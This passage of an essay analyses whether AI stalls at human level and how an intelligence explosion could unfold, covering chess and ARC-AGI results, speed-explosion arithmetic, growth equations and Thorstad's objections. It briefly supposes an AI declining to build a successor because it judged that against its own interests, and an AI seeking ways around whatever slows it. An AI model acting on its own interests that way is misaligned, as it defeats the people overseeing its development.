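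There was some evidence for such a pause as recently as last winter. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an annual reasoning contest, concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on whether their training had covered the relevant knowledge. Later results have weakened that evidence. Frieder's agents learned to play unfamiliar games without training on them. They tested guesses about the rules with short sequences of moves, then kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out.

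Models have also proved theorems that no human had written a proof for, so imitating people cannot set a hard ceiling on AI in general. But AI may still pass people quickly on tasks where it can check its answers and stay near their level for a while on tasks where it can't. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects something like this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he predicted that the OpenAI model would do best in areas where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

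### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky has also argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small on the scale of possible minds, though it looks vast to us. If crossing that gap also takes little work, AI should pass through the human range quickly.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that the range of human ability is narrow. A 1957 study of scientists found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while one scored 100. These comparisons include only people good enough to work in the field or enter the contest, so the full human range must be wider still.

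But the same page explains that such differences do not show how hard it is to build a better mind. People may differ so much partly because each of them carries a different set of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Engineers who built a mind at the lower end of the human range would therefore not necessarily find it easy to reach the top. Nor does the similarity of human brains show that people have similar abilities, since runners have nearly identical bodies and some are still several times faster than others.

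It is more useful to look at how long AI has taken to go from weak to excellent human performance. AI Impacts compiled several cases, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a fast-moving computer war game. A summary page from AI Impacts (2020) adds ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs.

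| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, between about 1956 and 1961 | Above the best human, 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

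The dates are rough. The 1957 chess rating comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a related project, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when AI first matched a beginner at those tasks.

How quickly AI crosses the human range also depends on whether we start timing from a field's early programs or from the start of one system's training. AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, went from random moves to superhuman play within hours by playing itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, doesn't count this as a fast crossing, because chess and Go programs had first reached a weak human level decades earlier. That is the right way to time a field of research, but the post concedes that the leap through self-play may be a better guide to how quickly very powerful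 systems would cross.

Chess shows that AI can cross the human range slowly without pausing at the human level. Programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when the best program first overtook the best human, gaining an average of 43 points a year. Over the next fourteen years they gained 47 points a year, reaching 3558. On this record, the rate of progress barely changed at the level of the world champion. Yudkowsky was right that the best human marks no natural limit in chess, but programs still took half a century to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest.

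### The ARC-AGI tests

The recent crossings have been much faster. The clearest examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. They were meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which players must discover both the rules and the goal.

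| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Leading models | | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figure is the best that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified for a commercial model at the time. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November results on ARC-AGI-3 and those of the annual contest, whose entrants have to work offline. The contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

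On ARC-AGI-3, the two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. This mattered far more than reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup across six levels of reasoning effort, and 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

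ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even after it could finish the games. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat that median on 96% of levels and needed about half as many moves on average. People were still much cheaper. Participants earned about $12.78 per game attempted, so the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts.

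These crossings took about eighteen months on one test and five to eight months on the other, but they are not directly comparable with the 49 years in chess. The baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is a typical member of the public, whereas the chess figure extends to the level of the world champion. A test can also exaggerate the speed of progress if most of its problems are about equally hard, for the same reason that championship results in chess can. A chess program that gains 43 rating points a year takes about 18 years to go from scoring 10% against a fixed opponent to scoring 90%, little more than a third of the time programs needed to cross the whole human range.

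Even if this effect made the ARC-AGI crossings look three times as fast as they were, they would still have taken only a few years, less time than the crossing took in any of the board games. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

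### Many crossings or one

Yudkowsky correctly expected an AI's abilities to be uneven. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering a network with loops, but it did badly at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. Some of the poor performance came from how the model was tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

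Other gaps are harder to attribute to the setup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It scored 37.6% on the part of a workplace test that checks, among other things, whether a model asks permission before acting and keeps personal data private. This was four times the previous best score, but most office workers would presumably do far better.

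Robotics is another area where strong models still fail often. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20%. How far behind the models are depends on the test. The same model scored 79 on a different test, described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. If scores on Ember-0 keep doubling with each new record, models will pass the human level quickly in robotics too.

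AI's most impressive results do not show that AI as a whole has passed the human level. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls that inference a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. The same mistake can be made with AI's weaknesses. Being clumsy with a robot arm does not put a model below the human level as a whole, just as being unable to drive does not put a mathematician below it.

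One version of Chalmers's argument avoids the problem because it does not assume a single scale of intelligence. It requires only that people can build systems better than themselves at one ability, such as programming. He says it is an open question whether other abilities would improve with it. People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, but machines need not follow the same pattern.

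The evidence therefore fits the claim that AI does not pause at the human level on individual tasks. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, and general-purpose models have recently gone from failing a new kind of problem to matching ordinary people within months. The evidence fits much less well with the idea that AI crosses the human level of general ability at a single point. Early computers already beat everyone at arithmetic, but AI still hasn't passed the best humans at every ability. The date of any general crossing depends on which abilities one counts and how much weight each gets.

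This partly confirms Yudkowsky's view that human-equivalent AI is a chimera, since no model has ever had a human balance of abilities. But his scheme of infrahuman and transhuman minds leaves out AI that is far above people in some ways and far below them in others. Such a system could last for years. It could also do much of the work of building its successor, because AI research needs some abilities much more than others and probably depends little on skill with a robot arm.

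## How faster thinking and self-improvement feed each other

The feedback loop between faster thinking and self-improvement has four links:

1. A faster AI does more thinking in each calendar year.
2. More thinking leads to more improvements to AI.
3. Some of those improvements make the AI better at improving AI.
4. The better improver makes its successor faster or more intelligent still, and the loop starts again.

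Any of these links can fail while the others hold.

Greater speed increases the total amount of thinking only if there are enough computers. If a model runs twice as fast but its owner can run only half as many copies, the total stays the same. Work whose steps must be done in order would still finish sooner.

More thinking brings few improvements if the AI spends most of its time waiting for experiments, training runs or new chips. By Amdahl's law, that waiting limits how much the whole project can speed up, though mathematics and other work that needs no equipment would still get faster. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a reason to think that most research has not reached this limit. Most laboratories close overnight so that people can sleep, which would make little sense if the instruments were holding up the work. Astronomers and particle physicists, by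 contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. If thinking became cheap, money would move into faster instruments, but Yudkowsky grants that building them takes much longer than rewriting a program.

An AI can improve without getting better at improving AI. A laboratory could spend years making its models better at drawing, or more efficient on phones, without making them better at research. Customers would get better products every year, but the pace of AI progress would still depend on human researchers.

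Finally, an AI that is better at improving AI may not produce its successor any faster. A more intelligent model might need so much computing power that it runs more slowly, or its predecessors might have already made the easy improvements. The earlier gains would remain, and progress would continue at a steady or falling rate. Chalmers adds that an AI able to build a better successor might choose not to, because people designed it that way or because it concluded that a successor was not in its interests.

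### The speed explosion

The simplest form of the loop is the speed explosion in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which leaves intelligence out. If computers double in speed with every two years of design work and AIs do that work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years. After ten of them, with about a day and a half to go, the AIs would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start.

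Chalmers credits this argument to Solomonoff's 1985 article. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky called his own version "not a technical argument". He considered it a pessimistic projection because it assumes that the AIs have exactly the same abilities as the people they replace, and it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence.

The total of four years assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. If each needs 50% more thinking than the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 calendar years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each needs twice as much thinking as the last, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth.

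Kurzweil once gave an answer close to that last case. Yudkowsky had asked him why his graph of computing power kept rising at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. (This was an impromptu answer, and Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.)

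Yudkowsky sees no reason why much faster minds should improve chips at the same rate as humans. In about 21 hours, minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. It is hard to believe that they would still need eighteen months to design each new generation of chips. This is a good argument for expecting some acceleration, but it does not show how much, since the factories that make the chips also take time to build.

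The total time can be finite even if speed does not double with every generation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a refinement by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the speed of each generation of machines with that of the first. If the second generation is 4 times as fast, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the calendar times are 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.3 years. If the generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit.

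By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to contribute much to AI self-improvement. The speed of individual processors had barely risen since 2004, and an AI that could quickly improve its own algorithms would not choose to wait years for a chip factory. He also points out that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. He kept the argument about accelerating hardware because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. In his version, computing speed first doubles in eighteen months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months.

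### Adding intelligence

The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, but Chalmers gives an example that combines them. Each machine builds a successor within two subjective years that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this can continue indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers does not expect literally unlimited growth, because the laws of physics set limits, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

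Self-improvement makes the machines more intelligent, and faster thinking shortens the time this takes. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At two years per generation, that is 98 years. If the machines' speed also doubles with each generation, each one takes half as long as the one before, and all 49 fit into four years.

Chalmers needs the intelligence explosion for the last of his three premises, the step from AI+ to superintelligence, which he calls the *amplification premise*. The argument goes roughly like this:

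1. The first AI+ is more intelligent than whoever created it.
2. A system more intelligent than its creator can design a better system than its creator could.
3. So it can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least as large a ratio.
4. The same reasoning applies to that successor, and to every one after it.
5. Enough steps of this size add up to superintelligence.

The third step assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the part of the argument most open to doubt. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

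However, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. A system less intelligent than humans could also start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself.

The five steps don't limit how long each one takes, so the word "soon" needs separate support. Chalmers suggests basing it on hardware speed, which links the speed explosion to the intelligence explosion in his argument. He adds that even if gains in intelligence diminished, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

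### Ladders, dominoes and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper uses a ladder and dominoes to illustrate what one improvement leads to. Yudkowsky argues that our instincts may tell us how much a single improvement would achieve, but that what matters is its combined effect with all the further improvements it triggers. Similarly, a person can judge how one domino will fall without knowing whether it will knock over a long row of others.

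Suppose that each improvement in the domino image triggers half of another one on average. An outside push of 100 improvements then leads to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If each triggers 0.9 of another, the total is 1,000, and at 0.99 it is 10,000. At 1 or more, the total has no limit. Just below 1, a small change in the average makes a very large difference to the total, so intuitions about single improvements are a poor guide.

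In 2013, Yudkowsky illustrated this feedback with nuclear fission, which works in the same way and has been measured. The physicist Enrico Fermi oversaw the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to 1.0006 more. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

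The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as short-lived fission products decayed. If the same multiplication factor had applied to the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, so the 1,200-fold difference in speed comes entirely from how long each generation takes.

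Yudkowsky asks the same question about thinking. If an AI puts its intelligence into improving AI, how much more intelligence does it get back, and how quickly can it reinvest that? He calls the answer the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, and sketches three possibilities:

- In an **intelligence fizzle**, each round of thinking brings back less than the one before. The easy discoveries are gone, and even millions of copies of a great mathematician such as John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
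- In an **intelligence combustion**, the return is slightly more than one. AI gradually takes over the world's intellectual work, and the economy grows faster and faster. In a forecast by Hanson that Yudkowsky cites, it comes to double in between a month and a year.
- In an **intelligence explosion**, the return is well above one and comes back quickly. An AI rewrites its own software or moves to more computers, and its abilities leave everyone else's far behind before anyone has built a new chip factory.

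Yudkowsky compares the time it takes to build new sensors and robotic tools to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it could keep growth slow even if the return was above one. He adds that the comparison is imperfect because an intelligent system, unlike uranium held back by a control rod, would look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

The 2013 paper also considers how capable an AI would have to be for the loop to start sustaining itself. Good's machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity, is more than the loop requires. An AI as good at computer science as a fast von Neumann working on many problems at once should be enough, if anything is, even if it were bad at persuading people. A slightly better optimizing compiler would surely not be enough. Yudkowsky's median guess was somewhere between the compiler and the von Neumann-level AI, and he admitted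 that it came mostly from ignorance.

### An equation for the loop

Economists often describe this kind of feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and *k* is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent *r* determines how the speed changes when capability doubles. (In the earlier equation da/dt = h + ra, *r* was a multiplier.) If *r* is 1, the speed doubles too, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, the speed more than doubles.

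Starting from A = 1, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is

A = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1))

When *r* is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and *A* passes every finite level before then. This is singular growth. With *k* equal to 1 a year, it gives these results:

| Exponent *r* | *A* after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | When *A* becomes infinite |
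|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | | 2 years |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, an exponent of 1 gives 2.7 and an exponent of 1.2 gives 3.1, a difference that any rough measure of capability could hide. After four years, the first curve has reached 55 and the second 3,125.

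In the equation, *A* goes to infinity in a finite time for the same reason as in the speed explosion. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the times add up to a finite total. That fraction is 71% when *r* is 1.5 and 87% when *r* is 1.2.

### Where the exponent comes from

The value of *r* can be broken down using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord presents it, the model is

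dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In this version, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The other two letters stand for the ways in which research disappoints:

- **λ (lambda)** measures how well researchers add up. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
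- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed team can keep improving technology by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, every doubling takes that team twice as long as the last. Economists call this "fishing out".

Now let AI do all the research, and let *A* stand for how efficiently it uses its computers. The amount of AI labour is then the amount of computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

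dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore singular if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the next one being harder to find. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If the values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. These values are only examples, and the real ones would have to be estimated from evidence.

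The speed explosion also fits this formula. It assumes that labour adds up perfectly and ideas never get harder to find, so λ is 1, β is 0 and *r* is 2. Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky corresponds to a β of 1, which lowers *r* to 1.

The value of λ probably depends on whether extra labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet to illustrate how poorly people's abilities combine. More than fifty thousand people took part at some point, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but Kasparov still won. He could read the team's discussions, which Yudkowsky acknowledges weakens the example. AIs might combine their abilities better, since one could copy what it had learned to all the others.

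Faster thinking strengthens self-improvement most directly by speeding up research without making coordination harder. If all the researchers think twice as fast and their experiments also run twice as fast, the same project takes half as long, however badly the researchers coordinate. A laboratory may therefore gain more by using an efficiency improvement to speed up its existing AI researchers than by using it to run extra copies, as long as experiments do not hold the faster researchers up.

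The model has two important limits. It assumes that AI does all the research, though Ord notes that more complicated versions mix human and AI labour. It also describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but not singular

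In the equation with *r*, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this gap is a side effect of the formula. Suppose that AI researchers work a little better when there are more of them, because they learn from one another, and that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. Then

dA/dt = A log A

With natural logarithms, time in years and a starting value of 2, *A* reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, since the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, but *A* is still finite at every date.

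After working out this form, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had already suggested it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Although people closely associate Kurzweil with the word "singularity", he thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely. He found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

AI does not improve continuously. If it did, growth of this kind would need an unusually well-balanced formula. With even slightly stronger feedback, growth would reach infinity in a finite time, and if ideas got harder to find, it could easily drop below exponential.

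### Loops that move in steps

In all the equations so far, every improvement starts to help immediately. In reality, somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can contribute. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

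In the four-year version of the speed explosion, the designers work at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they benefited from every small gain immediately, their speed would become infinite after 2.9 years instead of four.

How long one trip round the loop takes is the *generation time*. Ord's main result is that growth in steps is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

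- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that all of them together add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the generations together add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times do not add up to a finite total, only finitely many generations can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. But if infinitely many generations take place before some date, and their total gain has no upper limit, capability must pass every finite level by then. Both conditions must hold, and doing extremely well on one does not make up for failing the other.

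The next table compares a process whose generations always take a year with one whose generations keep halving in length. Both start with a capability of 1. Each generation adds the square of the current capability in the first process and 1 in the second.

| Time | Fixed generation time, adding A² | Halving generation time, adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 2 | 3 |
| 1.75 years | 2 | 4 |
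| 2 years | 6 | Past every finite level |
| 3 years | 42 | |
| 4 years | 1,806 | |
| 5 years | 3,263,442 | |

The process with the fixed generation time passes ten trillion in its sixth generation, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. If it grew continuously instead of in steps, the same rule would be dA/dt = A², and A would become infinite after one year. The halving process also becomes infinite in a finite time, although its gains never increase.

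But the singular case is also the less believable of the two. One minute before the two years are up, the system's capability is only 21. When it reaches 57, designing and building the next system has to take less time than one step of a processor that runs at two billion steps a second. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be in practice.

Ord sharpens the contrast with two hypothetical processes. The first has generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies its capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, its capability reaches a 620-digit number in the fourth generation, but the process isn't singular because its generation times have no finite sum. The second has generation times that shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and its capability gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This process is singular, although with times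 in years it would take about a century to reach the singularity.

The theorem also shows why generation time differs from doubling time, which researchers measure more often. In the process that adds A² every year, capability soon doubles many times within each generation, so its average doubling time falls towards zero. But each generation still takes a year, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

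### What would stop the explosion

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. AI can improve itself through loops of very different lengths. It might take decades to develop a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips, and months to find a better way of pretraining a model. An agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If the underlying model never changed, the agent would probably soon run out of improvements to make.

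Suppose that each generation of Chalmers's machines takes at least a month, however fast the machines think. The first five generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all later ones take one month each. From then on, intelligence grows exponentially, by 10% a month or about threefold a year, but never becomes infinite. A hundredfold gain still takes only about seven and a half years, compared with 98 years if every generation took 24 months.

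Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through roughly these phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate than before. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

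That ceiling could be lower than the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips might stop improving well before they reach the limits set by physics, and the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible mind. Training data could also lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. An intelligence explosion might therefore stop well short of perfect rationality, although people sometimes reason about its aftermath as if it could end only close to that point. Different explosions might also stop at different levels.

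A few measures of capability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Likewise, an infinite score on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, and such a system might still be bad at learning new things.

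Taking the logarithm of a measure, as chess ratings do with the odds of winning, doesn't change whether its growth is singular. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too.

An explosion would still be hard to recognize while it was happening. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a few months or years could settle it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tracking these times as well as capability seems sensible, since a fall from six months to six weeks would show that the loop was getting shorter even if each new model was only slightly better than the last.

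Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Suppose a measure of capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued for a year, capability would multiply about 310 times. It would still be finite on every future date, though the first few months might look like the start of a climb to infinity. Even a one-time speedup that doesn't change the shape of the curve could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, people would have one year to deal with what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

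## Whether the feedback is strong enough in practice

Each improvement to AI makes later research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. The equations can't show which effect is stronger, and there was little direct evidence until 2026.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Thorstad then gives five reasons to doubt that they would race far beyond it:

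1. Long-lasting explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into limits on energy, money and materials, and eventually into the laws of physics.
5. Intelligence rises much more slowly than the things engineers know how to increase, such as processing speed and memory.

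Thorstad asks for so much evidence because fast growth often doesn't last. A 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of world population and gave an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore have to show that growth would stay fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts singular growth, but someone who predicts only that AI will fit ten years of progress into one has much less to prove.

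The argument about bottlenecks applies Amdahl's formula again. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits are already visible in chips, whose transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

As evidence for the fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is partly due to the choice of scale, since a linear rise in a player's chess rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But neither ratings nor odds measure how much AI research a better AI can do, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

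### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad's second reason has the most data behind it. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Farming research in rich countries grew by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields rose more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. Bloom and colleagues, whom Thorstad cites, found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years only because the industry put vastly more people and money into the work.

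The usual reply is that AI would supply those extra researchers itself. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it. This is true, but the feedback loop can still speed up as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. In the speed explosion from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, the extra work cancels the extra speed only if each doubling needs 100% more research than the last. At 14%, the whole infinite series of doublings would take about 4.7 years instead of four.

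The best-known example of diminishing returns is, by itself, quite favourable to an explosion. The more doubtful assumption is that doubling the transistors doubles the research, although a gain of slightly more than 14% in research output per doubling would be enough. If Thorstad's fifth reason is right and each doubling adds the same fixed amount of research, output goes from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. By the seventh doubling the gain is down to 14%, and after that it is too small to keep up with the rising amount of research each doubling requires. Diminishing returns in the search for ideas are therefore a serious obstacle to an explosion mainly if better computers also bring diminishing returns in research ability.

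Chalmers's proportionality thesis would rule that out. It holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Also, some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis with very little support.

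Software matters more than chips here because AI can rewrite it without waiting for a new factory. Researchers can compare growth in software efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given performance takes, with growth in research effort. For chips, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, a ratio of roughly five. If AI did all the research and its output rose in proportion to its efficiency, any ratio above one would make each doubling come sooner than the last.

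Such a ratio is easy to get wrong. In an invented example, efficiency doubles six times while the number of researchers doubles three times, giving a ratio of two, which looks like an explosion. But if computing power for experiments also doubles nine times and gets half the weight, the combined research input doubles six times and the ratio falls to one. More efficient AI could multiply only the labour half of that input, so each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

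The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates *research taste* in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), whereas earlier work by Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on efficiency trends. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more productive. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate even without more computers or better coding.

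The group's simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power is available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses.

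Economists still have only a rough idea of how strong the feedback is. A July note from METR (2026) introduces *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists. The paper splits the feedback into separate effects and finds that the most uncertain is the extent to which better models speed up the search for better algorithms. Its estimates are rough and preliminary. The economists list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle, such as shortages of data or computing power, or models that improve at research but not at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

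### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computers. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold overnight, the number of computers would stay the same. Whether this limit would stall the feedback loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

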